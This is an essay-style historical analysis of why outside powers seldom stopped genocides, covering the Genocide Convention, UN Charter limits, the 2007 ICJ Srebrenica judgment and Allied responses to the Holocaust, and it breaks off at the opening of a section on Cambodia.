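# Why outside powers usually failed to stop genocides

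## The duty to prevent genocide and the means outsiders have

Genocide means acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Since 1951 a treaty has bound states to prevent and punish it. Yet outside powers, meaning states and international bodies that are neither the perpetrator nor the target, have seldom stopped a genocide in progress. Governments had a good deal of information about the murder of Europe's Jews during the Second World War, about Rwanda in 1994 and about Darfur in western Sudan from 2003, but in each case most of the victims were dead before outside action had much effect. But Indian troops ended the killing in East Pakistan in 1971, and Vietnamese troops overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979, though both governments had their own reasons for invading.

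Some of these episodes do not fit the legal definition of genocide well, so scholars also use the broader term "mass killing" for the deliberate killing of large numbers of civilians, whether or not it meets that definition.

### Lemkin and the 1948 Convention

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer who had fled to the United States, coined the word "genocide" from the Greek *genos* (race or tribe) and the Latin ending *-cide* (killing). The legal scholar William Schabas, in *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, traces its first use to Lemkin's book *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*, published in late 1944. Lemkin opposed absolute sovereignty, the idea that a government's conduct inside its own borders is nobody else's business. Maddox (2015), in *Liberat[ing] Mankind from such an Odious Scourge*, quotes his reply that sovereignty could not be "conceived as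 the right to kill millions of innocent people".

The Nuremberg trial of the leading Nazis left much of that idea intact. The judges confined crimes against humanity to acts after the outbreak of war in September 1939, which excluded what a government did to its own people in peacetime. Cuba, Panama and India raised this gap at the UN General Assembly in late 1946. Lemkin lobbied the delegations with pamphlets, petitions and personal letters. According to Facing History's *Negotiating the Convention on the Punishment and Prevention*, the most likely supporters were small states and states in conflict with powerful neighbours. On 9 December 1948 the Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention by a unanimous vote of the 56 states taking part. It came into force in January 1951.

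Article II defines genocide as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy a protected group as such: killing its members, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. Political groups are not protected. The negotiators also voted to leave out cultural genocide, apart from the transfer of children, and rejected by a large margin an amendment on forcing people from their homes. Courts have since cited those debates when holding that ethnic cleansing is not in itself genocide. Schabas, in *Genocide in International Law*, connects the narrowness of the crime with the extraordinary duties that states take on once it applies. One result is that governments facing a massacre can spend a long time debating whether it is genocide, which Schabas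 says is often a sterile debate.

The duty to prevent comes from Article I, in which the parties confirm that genocide is a crime in peace and in war and "undertake to prevent and to punish" it. Belgium's delegate had asked for a solemn commitment with practical force rather than a mere declaration. In the United Nations debate of 6 October 1948, the Netherlands proposed wording close to the final text, except that states would prevent and punish genocide "in accordance with the following articles". Denmark's delegate wanted those words removed, and they do not appear in the treaty. The delegates argued mainly over whether the article belonged in the preamble or in the body. Poland's delegate thought the article useless. Britain's delegate, Hartley Shawcross, thought it harmless, but unnecessary if genocide was already a crime. The treaty does not define prevention, which Maddox counts among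 its weaknesses.

### Why no one in particular must act

An early draft, proposed by the UN Secretariat in 1947, went further and would have required states to do everything in their power to support UN action against genocide. *Memorandum of Law on Jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention* (Boyle, 1993), a pleading for Bosnia that reviews the negotiating history, also describes repeated Soviet proposals to make states report every case to the Security Council, the UN body responsible for peace and security. Other delegations rejected these proposals. The United States feared that governments would ask the Council to make political decisions on disputes that belonged in court.

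On the night of 11 November 1948, the drafting committee voted 21 to 18 to delete Article VIII, the clause on calling in the UN. The next morning France, Iran and the Soviet Union proposed a replacement that would have allowed, but not required, states to bring cases of genocide to the Security Council or, if necessary, to the General Assembly, so that the Council might take measures. The United Nations' *Hundred and Second Meeting* (1948) records the American delegate's objection that the decision would rest with the Council, where a permanent member could veto it. Ecuador's delegate saw no need to repeat rights that states already had under the UN Charter. The committee rejected the replacement 27 to 13, and the French delegate complained that no body now had competence to deal with genocide.

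The negotiators later restored a mild form of the article as Article VIII, under which any party "may call upon the competent organs of the United Nations" to take whatever action those organs consider appropriate. Writing in 2008, Schabas called the provision largely superfluous and knew of only one use, by the United States over Darfur in September 2004. The negotiators did not set up a body to monitor compliance, though most later human rights treaties have one. In the current talks on a treaty against crimes against humanity, no state has proposed even a clause like Article VIII, according to International Law Blog's *The collective dimension of the obligation to prevent crimes against humanity* (2026).

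The duty to prevent therefore rests on more than 150 states at once, with no rule for deciding which of them goes first.

### Sovereignty, Chapter VII and the veto

When states act to prevent genocide, they must comply with the UN Charter, which was adopted in 1945, three years before the Convention. Article 2(4) bars members from using force against another state's territory or independence. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. Maddox sees an inherent contradiction between that rule and the duty to prevent genocide.

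Article 2(7) reduces the contradiction on paper because it makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII of the Charter, which lets the Security Council act without the target state's consent. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order sanctions that bind every member, and it can authorise force if it judges sanctions inadequate. The founders had wars between states in mind, but since the early 1990s the Council has repeatedly treated violence inside a single country as a threat to the peace. International law therefore allows the Council to act against a government that kills its own people, but does not allow a neighbour or a great power to send troops without the Council's approval. The duty to prevent genocide does not change this. Just Security, discussing the parallel duty for crimes against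 humanity, lists diplomatic, political and economic measures as lawful and rules out unilateral military intervention.

Much therefore depends on how the Council votes. It has fifteen members, and a decision on sanctions or force needs nine votes in favour and none against from the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. Most of the veto's effect does not show in the voting record, since diplomats rarely press a draft that they expect to lose. A rescue also requires more than a resolution, because the UN has no army and the Council can authorise force only if some government is willing to supply it. World leaders restated all this in 2005 as the Responsibility to Protect, or R2P, and kept the decision on force with the Council, case by case, according to the United Nations' *Sustained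 implementation of the responsibility to protect* (2026).

Peacekeeping differs from enforcement, and confusing the two has led to deaths. The UN improvised peacekeeping in its first decades, and the Charter has no provision for it. Peacekeepers deploy with the consent of the host government and usually of the other main parties. They stay impartial and use force only to defend themselves or their mandate, and the governments that lend the troops can withdraw them. An enforcement mission does not need the host government's consent, but it does need the numbers, weapons and orders to fight that government's army. Since 1999 the Security Council has often given peacekeepers Chapter VII authority to protect civilians, which blurs the legal distinction. In practice they still depend on the host government for visas, fuel and freedom of movement, which is a serious weakness when that government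 is doing the killing.

### What the International Court of Justice held in 2007

For almost sixty years, no court had settled what the undertaking in Article I to prevent genocide required. The case that tested it concerned Srebrenica, a Bosnian town where Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys in July 1995. Bosnia had already sued the Yugoslav state, whose legal successor is Serbia, before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ (2007) decided by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not itself committed genocide, and by eleven to four that it had not been an accomplice. The court also found, by twelve to three, that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica.

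The ICJ rejected Serbia's argument that the Genocide Convention is essentially about prosecuting individuals. Its *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) explains that Article I creates obligations separate from those in the later articles. These include a duty not to commit genocide, since it would be paradoxical to require states to prevent genocide while leaving them free to commit it. A state still has a duty to prevent genocide after it or anyone else has called on the UN to act.

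The duty to prevent genocide begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that it will occur. The state need not be certain, or wait for a ruling that the killing meets the definition. Complicity, by contrast, requires that a state gave help with full knowledge of the genocide. Belgrade had armed and financed the Bosnian Serbs, but the Court found no conclusive proof that it knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica, which the perpetrators made only shortly before they began. Still, Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the danger. On 14 July, during the massacre, the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, had pressed the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, about the prisoners. The American general Wesley Clark later testified that Milošević admitted having warned the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, against the massacre; Milošević denied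 saying so. A state that ignores the risk breaches the duty only if genocide then occurs.

A state can meet its duty to prevent genocide even if the genocide happens, because the duty concerns the state's conduct rather than the result. It must use all means reasonably available, and it is responsible if it "manifestly failed" to take measures within its power that might have helped prevent the genocide. Serbia could not escape responsibility by arguing that Mladić would have gone ahead anyway. Such a claim is hard to prove, and the judges added that several states acting together might succeed where one would fail.

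How much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the killers, which the ICJ measured by geographical distance, by political and other links, and by what the law allows the state to do. Serbia had more influence than any other party to the Convention but had shown no sign of using it. The duty applies to every party able to contribute to restraining genocide "in any degree", but it is heaviest for the perpetrator's patron, the outside power that supplies the arms, money or diplomatic cover, which is often the government least inclined to interfere.

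The judgment gave reluctant governments little to fear. Serbia could not excuse its breach by arguing that action would have been futile, but Bosnia received no compensation because nobody could show with sufficient certainty that Serbian action would have averted the massacre. Serbia's only penalty for failing to prevent it was a declaration that it had breached its duty. Forlati, in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, criticises the judges for leaving the content of the duty undeveloped and attaching responsibility only to manifest breaches. A neighbouring state that backs the perpetrators now knows roughly what the law requires of it, but the obligations of a distant state with some money and a few diplomats remain unclear. Governments deciding about Cambodia in the 1970s or Rwanda in 1994 did not have even this much guidance.

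### What outsiders can do

Outside powers can take many steps to stop a genocide before invading, and most of these need neither an army nor the Security Council. Most people are thinking of invasion when they ask why nobody stopped a genocide.

| Response | What outsiders do | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Publish evidence, name those responsible, threaten later trials | Information and a willingness to use it |
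| Refuge | Open borders, issue visas, help people escape | A decision by the receiving government |
| Diplomacy | Press the perpetrators or their patron, mediate, broker access for aid | Contacts and some influence |
| Ending support | Stop the perpetrators' arms, money or diplomatic cover | A decision by the patron |
| Sanctions | Freeze assets, ban travel, cut trade or arms sales | National law; a Council decision to bind all states |
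| Peacekeepers | Guard civilians, camps and aid routes | A mandate, the host's consent and lent troops |
| Authorised force | Defend safe areas, close airspace, defeat the killers | A Chapter VII resolution and a willing army |
| Invasion without authorisation | Occupy territory or overthrow the government | An army able to win; unlawful except in self-defence |

Several of these means save lives without ending the killing. A country that admits 50,000 refugees keeps them alive even if the killing they fled continues unchanged. Ending the killing and reducing it are therefore separate results. Third-party restraint covers both, including killing that perpetrators forgo because they expect a reaction from abroad. Outside powers failed to stop a genocide if nothing they did ended it before the perpetrators had finished, lost a war or given up. Whether they deserve blame depends on which of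 these means they had available but did not use.

Explanations of outside powers' inaction fall into five groups. They overlap; Maddox, for example, argues that sovereignty, political interest and the defects of the Convention reinforced one another in Cambodia, Rwanda and Darfur. But the explanations point to different remedies, so it matters which fits a given case.

- Outsiders did not know what was happening, or did not believe the reports they had.
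- They knew, and judged the cost in soldiers, money or other interests too high.
- They could not have done much, because the killing was too fast, too remote or too well defended.
- Rules and institutions blocked them, above all the norm of non-intervention and the Security Council veto.
- They backed the perpetrator, and wanted it to survive more than they wanted the killing to end.

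## The Holocaust, 1938–1945

Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews during the Second World War. Until the autumn of 1941, other governments could save Jews by issuing visas, because Germany wanted Jews to leave and usually let them go. In October 1941 the German authorities banned emigration. From then on, most of the people in danger were behind German lines, and a visa was little use to someone who could not reach the border. Poland's Jews, the largest group of victims, had little chance to leave even before the ban, because Germany invaded in September 1939 and soon began shutting them into ghettos.

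### Refuge, 1938–1941

By 1938 about 150,000 German Jews, one in four, had fled, and Germany's annexation of Austria that March brought another 185,000 Jews under Nazi rule. President Franklin Roosevelt called an international conference on the refugees, and delegates from 32 countries met in July at Évian, a French resort. Most expressed sympathy but gave reasons why their countries could take no more people. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, in *The Evian Conference*, names the Dominican Republic as the only exception. The American delegation did not offer to raise the immigration quotas that Congress had set in 1924. According to the Australian educational page *Evian Conference*, Britain insisted on keeping Palestine, which it governed, off the agenda. The German government called it "astounding" that countries which criticised its treatment of the Jews would not admit them.

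After Nazi mobs attacked Jews and burned synagogues across Germany in November 1938, Britain took in about 10,000 refugee children without their parents. The United States filled its combined German and Austrian quota of 27,370 in 1939, but more than 300,000 people were on the waiting list, and a bill to admit 20,000 refugee children failed in Congress. In May 1939 Britain limited Jewish immigration to Palestine to 75,000 people over five years. That month the liner *St. Louis* carried 937 passengers, almost all of them Jewish refugees, to Havana. Cuba turned most of them away, the United States did not let them land, and the ship went back to Europe, where 254 of the passengers later died in the Holocaust.

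American policy tightened once the war began, partly because officials feared that Germany would plant spies among the refugees. In June 1940 Breckinridge Long, the assistant secretary of state responsible for visas, advised colleagues that consuls could use administrative devices to "postpone and postpone and postpone" granting visas. US Treasury officials later described the wartime rules in an angry memorandum, *Report on the Acquiescence of FDR Government* (1944), reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library. Consuls refused many applicants who had close relatives in Axis territory, on the theory that Germany could blackmail them. Each application needed two affidavits of sponsorship, each supported by letters from two reputable Americans. The Treasury officials thought the security argument was a pretext, since the government could have interned refugees on arrival and investigated them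 there.

Easier visas would have saved many people, though only a small share of the Holocaust's victims. Germany murdered between 160,000 and 180,000 of its own Jews and about 65,000 of Austria's. A more generous policy toward Jews from the two countries could have saved roughly that many at most, which is around 4 per cent of all the victims but more people than any later rescue effort saved.

### The news of 1942 and the Allied declaration

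The Allies had evidence of mass murder well before they acknowledged a plan to exterminate the Jews. On 12 September 1941 British intelligence told Winston Churchill that German police were killing every Jew they captured. In January 1942 the Soviet government publicly described mass executions of Jews. These reports concerned shootings behind the eastern front, and few officials concluded from them that Germany meant to kill all the Jews of Europe.

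In July 1942 Eduard Schulte, a German mining executive who secretly opposed the Nazis, travelled to Switzerland with news of a German plan to murder Europe's Jews. The news reached Gerhart Riegner, the World Jewish Congress's representative in Geneva. On 8 August Riegner asked the American and British consulates to cable a warning to Jewish leaders in their countries. Unaware that the killing was already under way, he reported that Germany was considering the murder of three and a half to four million Jews that autumn, perhaps with prussic acid.

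According to *The Riegner Telegram*, by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the senior American diplomat in Switzerland called the message a "war rumor inspired by fear". The State Department decided not to pass it to Rabbi Stephen Wise, the intended recipient. The British Foreign Office worried about "embarrassing repercussions" but delivered its copy to Sydney Silverman, a member of Parliament, who forwarded it. Wise received it on 29 August. Sumner Welles, the under secretary of state, asked Wise to say nothing in public while he checked, and confirmed the news on 24 November. The next day, American newspapers reported, mostly on their inside pages, that Germany had already killed two million Jews.

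Some of this delay came from honest disbelief. When the Polish courier Jan Karski described the killing to Felix Frankfurter, a Jewish justice of the US Supreme Court, Frankfurter said he was unable to believe him (Baron, *The Auschwitz Report*, 2023). But ignorance cannot explain what governments did after November 1942.

On 17 December eleven Allied governments and the French National Committee declared that Germany was carrying out Hitler's intention to exterminate the Jewish people in Europe. They condemned this "bestial policy of cold-blooded extermination" and promised to punish those responsible, but did not promise to rescue anyone. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, read the text in the House of Commons, and Hansard's *United Nations Declaration* records the exchange that followed. Eden told Silverman that what Britain could do at this stage "must inevitably be slight". Another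 member asked whether Allied countries would welcome Jews who escaped, and Eden answered that they would like to help but mentioned security formalities and "immense geographical and other difficulties". Eleanor Rathbone asked whether the declaration would also go to Hitler's unwilling allies, who might be able to rescue many people, but Hansard records no answer.

Eden was right about the geography. Jewish Currents' *December 17* puts the number of Jews killed in 1942 at about 2.7 million. Most were killed in occupied Poland and farther east, while the nearest American and British armies had landed in North Africa only a month earlier.

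### Bermuda and the War Refugee Board

The declaration and the newspaper reports increased public pressure for rescue, and the American and British governments responded with a conference. Three delegates from each country met in Bermuda from 19 to 30 April 1943, while the Jews of the Warsaw ghetto were fighting the German troops sent to destroy it. *Summary of Bermuda Conference Recommendations*, by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, explains that under their instructions the American delegates could not promise money for relief, carry refugees long distances or suggest that Congress might raise the quotas. The delegates considered moving refugees from Spain to North Africa and revived a committee created at Évian. Its executive did not meet until August and began no rescue project that year.

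The governments kept the Bermuda Conference's recommendations secret. According to JTA's *Results of Bermuda Conference Will Soon Be Apparent, State Department Says*, the State Department said the delegates had usefully sorted proposals into what was possible in wartime and what was not. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial institution, describes the conference as an attempt to create an illusion of action.

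The dispute inside Roosevelt's administration reached a crisis over a licence to send money to Europe. In the spring of 1943 the World Jewish Congress proposed to pay for relief in France and Romania and for the evacuation of Jews from Romania, which required government permission because the money would go into enemy territory. The Treasury told the State Department on 16 July that it was ready to license the transfer. State Department officials, the American legation in Bern and the British government objected. Treasury officials wrote that the British were worried about "the difficulties of disposing of any considerable number of Jews" if the plan succeeded. The State Department issued the licence on 13 December. Riegner said years later, in JTA's *Special Interview the Long Night*, that by then "there was no reality to the whole scheme".

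While pursuing the licence, the Treasury staff found that the State Department had tried early in 1943 to stop Riegner's reports from reaching the United States. Their memorandum of 13 January 1944 accused officials there of "wilful attempts to prevent action". Congress was meanwhile considering a resolution calling for a rescue commission. Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau and two of his officials took the evidence to Roosevelt on 16 January. On 22 January Roosevelt created the War Refugee Board and ordered it to rescue victims of enemy persecution so far as this did not interfere with winning the war.

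The War Refugee Board was small and relied mostly on private money, including almost $15 million from the JDC, an American Jewish relief agency. By the time the Board opened, Germany and its collaborators had killed more than five million Jews, according to the National WWII Museum's *The War Refugee Board*. The Board's first director, John Pehle, later called its work "little and late".

Estimates of how many people the War Refugee Board saved range from tens of thousands, in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *War Refugee Board*, to 200,000. The historian David Wyman reached the higher figure partly by including some 120,000 Jews who survived in Budapest. More than half of his estimate therefore depends on how much the board contributed to stopping the deportations from Hungary.

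### Hungary, March to July 1944

Hungary was Germany's ally, and about 800,000 people whom its laws treated as Jews still lived there at the start of 1944. Its head of state, the regent Miklós Horthy, had passed severe anti-Jewish laws but resisted German demands for deportation. His reasons were not mainly humane. In a letter of May 1943, quoted in Pastor's *A New Historical Myth from Hungary* (2019), he assured Hitler that Hungary would deport its Jews as soon as conditions allowed.

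German troops occupied Hungary on 19 March 1944 because its government was looking for a way out of the war. Horthy stayed on as regent and accepted a pro-German cabinet under Döme Sztójay. Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportations, brought only about 65 men. In the provinces, it was mostly some 200,000 Hungarian gendarmes, policemen and officials who rounded up Jews and forced them onto trains.

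The trains began running on 15 May. By 9 July they had taken 437,402 people, an average of about 7,800 a day, according to figures from the German envoy, Edmund Veesenmayer. Nearly all went to Auschwitz, where the SS gassed most of them on arrival.

Two prisoners, Rudolf Vrba and Alfred Wetzler, had escaped from Auschwitz in April and dictated a detailed report on the gas chambers to Jewish leaders in Slovakia. A copy reached Nathan Schwalb, a Zionist youth representative in Geneva, on 17 May, two days after the deportations began. Schwalb gave it to Roswell McClelland of the War Refugee Board. Baron found that copy in Roosevelt's presidential library, in German without a translation. The report had little effect in Switzerland until mid-June, when another copy reached Riegner and a Czechoslovak diplomat. The BBC and the Swiss press then reported the story.

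Eichmann had also offered to release up to a million Jews in exchange for 10,000 trucks and other goods. Joel Brand, a member of a Jewish rescue committee in Budapest, carried the offer out of Hungary, and the British arrested him in Syria. *Negotiations and Rescue Efforts* (2025) doubts that Britain could have supplied trucks to the German army or risked the Soviet reaction. Some historians think that the SS chief, Heinrich Himmler, really wanted a channel for a separate peace with the West. Another member of the committee, Rudolf Kasztner, did buy the release of 1,684 people, who reached Switzerland later that year.

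From June, Horthy received warnings in quick succession. The US House Foreign Affairs Committee publicly called on Hungary to stop, as a 21 June report reprinted in Papers Past's *Call to Hungary* shows. In telegram *840.48 Refugees/6290a*, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull asked the Vatican for a papal appeal, and Pope Pius XII wrote to Horthy on 25 June. The king of Sweden also appealed to him.

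On 26 June, Elizabeth Wiskemann, a British press attaché in Switzerland, and Richard Lichtheim of the Jewish Agency there sent London a request out of frustration. It called for bombing the death camp and the Budapest offices organising the deportations, and named seventy Hungarians and Germans as responsible. They expected the Allies to ignore it, but meant it as a threat and sent it uncoded so that Hungarian intelligence would read it, which it did.

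| Date in 1944 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Roosevelt warns that the Allies will punish those who take part in deportations |
| 15 May | Mass deportations begin |
| 6 June | Allied troops land in Normandy |
| 25–26 June | The pope writes to Horthy; Hull repeats Roosevelt's warning; the uncoded telegram goes to London |
| 2 July | American bombers attack Budapest |
| 6–7 July | Horthy orders the deportations to stop |
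| 9 July | The last five trains leave the provinces |
| 15 October | Germany overthrows Horthy |

The order came just before the authorities were due to deport the Jews of Budapest. It did not stop every train at once. A passage from Jonathan Freedland's book on Vrba's escape, which Far Outliers (2026) reprints, describes one train that turned back on Horthy's orders and another that still left on 20 July.

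### Why Horthy stopped the trains

On 6 July Sztójay told Veesenmayer why Horthy had stopped the deportations. He cited the more lenient treatment of Jews in Romania and Slovakia and the many foreign telegrams, appeals and threats. He then confided what the intercepted telegrams contained, including the proposed bombing of offices in Budapest and the list of seventy names. Baron takes this conversation as confirmation that the Auschwitz report, through the people who spread it, was the main cause of the halt. It is good contemporary evidence that Hungary's leaders had taken note of the threats, but Sztójay was justifying the decision to an angry ally and had good reason to emphasise foreign pressure.

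The bombing of Budapest on 2 July made the threats more credible. DAACDA, an Austrian database of the air war, lists 620 aircraft in the attack. The Allies were attacking military and industrial targets, but *Negotiations and Rescue Efforts* cites the historian Yehuda Bauer's view that Horthy mistook the raid for retaliation.

Pastor puts more weight on Horthy's fear for himself. Thousands of gendarmes had gathered in the capital for the deportation, and Horthy suspected that they meant to overthrow him. Pastor cites Holocaust historians who conclude that the plan to deport the Budapest Jews failed mainly because of this fear. Jeszenszky, in *The Controversy About 1944 in Hungary and the Escape of Budapest's Jews* (2020), credits Horthy's order and Colonel Ferenc Koszorús's armoured unit, which he says forced the gendarmes to leave. Pastor replies that the gendarmes obeyed Horthy and had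 already gone when the tanks arrived, and that Koszorús exaggerated the story in his memoirs. Veesenmayer reported at the time that he saw no serious sign of a coup. Jeszenszky accepts that the plot may have been only a rumour, so he and Pastor disagree mostly about Koszorús's part and Horthy's reputation.

A suspected coup can explain why Horthy acted that week and why he sent the gendarmes away, but not why he turned against deportations he had tolerated for seven weeks. New information alone does not explain that change either. Baron thinks Horthy probably received the Auschwitz report in the second half of May, and Pastor thinks he had known since 1943 what happened to deported Jews.

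The most convincing account of why Horthy stopped the deportations is that he took foreign threats seriously once he expected the countries making them to win the war. He could then act on them because the deportations depended on Hungarian manpower, which he could withdraw. The threats alone do not explain his decision, because the warning that Hull sent on 26 June used the text that Roosevelt had issued on 24 March, which had not prevented anything then. Between the two warnings, the Allies had landed in France and the Soviet army had begun a huge offensive in the east. A museum guide on Hungaricana, a Hungarian archive site, says that the landings made Horthy more confident. Veesenmayer had suggested in June that Horthy's protests were an alibi for the British and Americans in case the war ended badly.

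### After the halt

Later in July, Horthy offered to let some Jews leave. Under the terms recorded in the War Cabinet's *Hungarian Offer to Allow Jews to Leave Hungary* (1944), children under ten with foreign visas and people of any age with certificates for Palestine could go if Britain and the United States found room for them. The War Refugee Board wanted to accept everyone Hungary released from Budapest. The board's historian, Erbelding, writes that the Americans told the British they could sign this reply but not edit it. The two governments still took thirty days to answer, according to the Holocaust Memorial Museum of San Antonio's *Hungarian Jews*, and by then Germany had closed the exits. A faster answer might not have got many people out, because Hitler would agree to limited emigration only if the deportation of everyone else resumed.

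Eichmann planned to resume the deportations on 25 August, but Himmler cancelled the operation at the last moment. Romania had changed sides two days earlier, opening Hungary's border to the Soviet army. In October Horthy tried to take Hungary out of the war too, but on the 15th Germany deposed him and gave power to the Arrow Cross, the Hungarian fascist party.

The killing resumed, but without deportations to Auschwitz. Arrow Cross gunmen shot as many as 20,000 Jews on the banks of the Danube that winter, and the new government marched tens of thousands more toward Austria as forced labourers. Diplomats from Sweden, Switzerland and other neutral states issued protective papers that often saved their holders, as WW2 Days' *Nazi-Backed Arrow Cross Seize Power in Hungary* describes. The best known of them, Raoul Wallenberg of Sweden, had come to Budapest in July with the War Refugee Board's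 support.

Soviet troops took the eastern half of Budapest in January 1945. Hungarian Review's *19 March 1944* puts the city's Jewish population the previous summer at 250,000 and says that at least 60 per cent survived. Other estimates of the population range from well over 150,000 to nearly 300,000, partly because so many people were in hiding. On any of these figures, Horthy's order to stop the deportations probably saved more lives than any other decision by a government allied to Germany in 1944. He gave it after the provinces had lost almost all their Jews.

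### The dispute over bombing Auschwitz

Others besides Wiskemann and Lichtheim also asked for air attacks. In May, Slovak Jewish leaders appealed for the bombing of the railway lines from Hungary, and in June an American Orthodox Jewish leader, Jacob Rosenheim, asked the War Refugee Board for the same. Pehle passed the idea to the War Department on 24 June but expressed doubts about it. On 4 July John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, refused, saying that a raid would divert aircraft needed for decisive operations elsewhere. The department had not studied whether a raid was feasible.

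In London, Churchill told Eden on 7 July to get what he could out of the air force. Churchill (1944), in a letter published as *Churchill's reaction*, called the murder of Hungary's Jews "one of the greatest and most horrible crimes ever committed". The Air Ministry replied that Auschwitz was too far for British bombers, which flew at night, and in September the Foreign Office turned down the idea of bombing the camp. Pehle read the full Auschwitz report in November and then urged McCloy to destroy the gas chambers, which the SS had stopped using a few days earlier. McCloy refused again.

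By the spring of 1944, American heavy bombers at Foggia in southern Italy were close enough to bomb Auschwitz, about 620 miles away. On 20 August, 127 of them bombed a synthetic fuel and rubber plant less than five miles from the gas chambers, and they attacked it again in September and December.

Accuracy was a much bigger difficulty. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found after the war that only about 20 per cent of bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. At Birkenau, the part of Auschwitz that held the main gas chambers, many of the barracks were less than 1,000 feet from the chambers. On 13 September stray bombs from a raid on the plant killed about 40 prisoners in the main camp. Even an accurate American raid in August on an arms factory beside the Buchenwald camp killed more than 300 prisoners. A raid on the gas chambers would probably have killed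 hundreds of prisoners, and several raids could have killed thousands. Leon Kubowitzki, a senior official of the World Jewish Congress, opposed bombing the camp at the time for this reason.

Wyman suggested that fighter-bombers or low-flying British Mosquitoes would have been more precise. American P-38 fighters had flown a similar distance from Italy in June to dive-bomb a Romanian refinery. James Kitchens, an air force historian, objected in *The Bombing of Auschwitz Re-examined* (1994) that the P-38s had suffered heavy losses on that raid, and that commanders had neither suitable Mosquito squadrons in Italy nor good enough target information. Stuart Erdheim, in *Could the Allies Have Bombed Auschwitz-Birkenau?* (1997), answered that air forces regularly planned attacks of this kind and could have gathered the information if ordered to. Reconnaissance aircraft had photographed Auschwitz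 since April, but the analysts were looking for the factory.

The number of lives that could have been saved depends on the date of the decision. Wyman thought that a quick response to the earliest appeals would probably have stopped the deportation of Hungary's Jews. That would have required a decision in May, when the Auschwitz report was still untranslated in Switzerland. Bunk's *Why the U.S. Bombed Auschwitz, But Didn't Save the Jews* argues that the deportations themselves were no secret, which weakens the excuse that Washington learned of them too late. But if Washington had agreed to Pehle's request on 24 June, it would have had two weeks to act before Horthy ended the deportations anyway.

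Bombing later in the summer could still have saved lives. About 67,000 Jews from the Łódź ghetto reached Auschwitz in August and about 18,000 from the Theresienstadt ghetto in the autumn, and most of them died. Opponents reply that German crews repaired railways within days and that the SS could have gone back to shooting, which had already killed well over a million people. But shooting would have been slower and needed more men when Germany was short of them. Wyman's supporters think the delay could have saved tens of thousands, which is plausible for July and August, though nobody can prove it.

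### Three accounts of rescue

Wyman's *The Abandonment of the Jews* (1984) makes the strongest case against the American government. Wyman argued that Roosevelt could have created the War Refugee Board in November 1942 but waited fourteen months, until political pressure forced him to act. The United States admitted about 21,000 refugees while it was at war with Germany, a tenth of what the quotas allowed. Wyman blamed the State Department and public antisemitism, and faulted the churches, the press and divided Jewish organisations for applying too little pressure.

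William Rubinstein rejected nearly all of this in *The Myth of Rescue* (1997). He argued that Jews under German rule were prisoners rather than refugees, and that no plan proposed at the time could have saved those who died. He also defended the democracies' record before the war, calculating that about 72 per cent of Germany's Jews had escaped before emigration became impossible.

In *FDR and the Jews* (2013), Richard Breitman and Allan Lichtman describe how Roosevelt's policy toward Jews changed. He did little in his first term, when he was fighting the Depression. He did more in 1938 and 1939, when he called the Évian conference and let thousands of German visitors stay in the country. From 1940 he put security and the war first, but in 1944 he supported the War Refugee Board. They conclude that he often put other priorities ahead of rescue, but did more than most leaders of the time.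 They doubt that bombing Auschwitz would have stopped the killing.

For the period before October 1941, the evidence supports Wyman, who argued the case for those years in an earlier book, *Paper Walls* (1968). Rubinstein's 72 per cent includes people who fled to France or the Netherlands, where the Germans caught them. It also does not show that hundreds of thousands were still waiting for American visas. Consuls could have admitted more people under the existing law. Breitman and Lichtman explain that Roosevelt did not push harder because unemployment was high and Congress might have cut the quotas, but his administration itself chose to slow down visas in 1940.

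Rubinstein is mostly right about occupied Poland in 1942. The SS killed quickly and far from any Allied army, and no government there could protect the victims. Even if Roosevelt had created the War Refugee Board the day after Wise's announcement, it could have done very little for the Jews of Warsaw.

His argument is much weaker for Germany's allies, whose governments could still refuse its demands. Early in 1943, Romania signalled that it might release some 70,000 Jews for payment, but the American and British governments showed little interest. Nobody knows whether Romania would have kept its word or Germany would have let the refugees through. In Hungary, outside pressure failed in March 1944 and succeeded only after Normandy. That counts against Wyman's larger hopes for 1943, when Germany's allies had less reason to fear defeat. Breitman and Lichtman's account fits this part of the war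 best, since it allows for both the late success and the months that the State Department wasted. But it is mainly a study of one president and does less to explain Britain, which controlled entry to Palestine and feared that rescue might succeed on a large scale.

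## Cambodia, 1975–1979

The Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's communist movement, ruled the country from 17 April 1975 to 7 January 1979 and caused the deaths of about a fifth of its people. Cambodia had joined the Genocide Convention in 1950, but no other party brought a case against it at the International Court of Justice. The killing ended when Vietnam, which was fighting a border war with the regime, invaded and overthrew it. Most governments condemned the invasion, and the UN continued to seat the Khmer Rouge as Cambodia's representatives.

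### What the Khmer Rouge did

In 1970 General Lon Nol, with American support, overthrew Prince Norodom Sihanouk, who had tried to keep Cambodia out of the war in Vietnam. Sihanouk then allied himself with the communists he had once fought. His popularity helped them, and American bombing probably did too. The bombing killed tens of thousands of civilians before Congress stopped it in August 1973.

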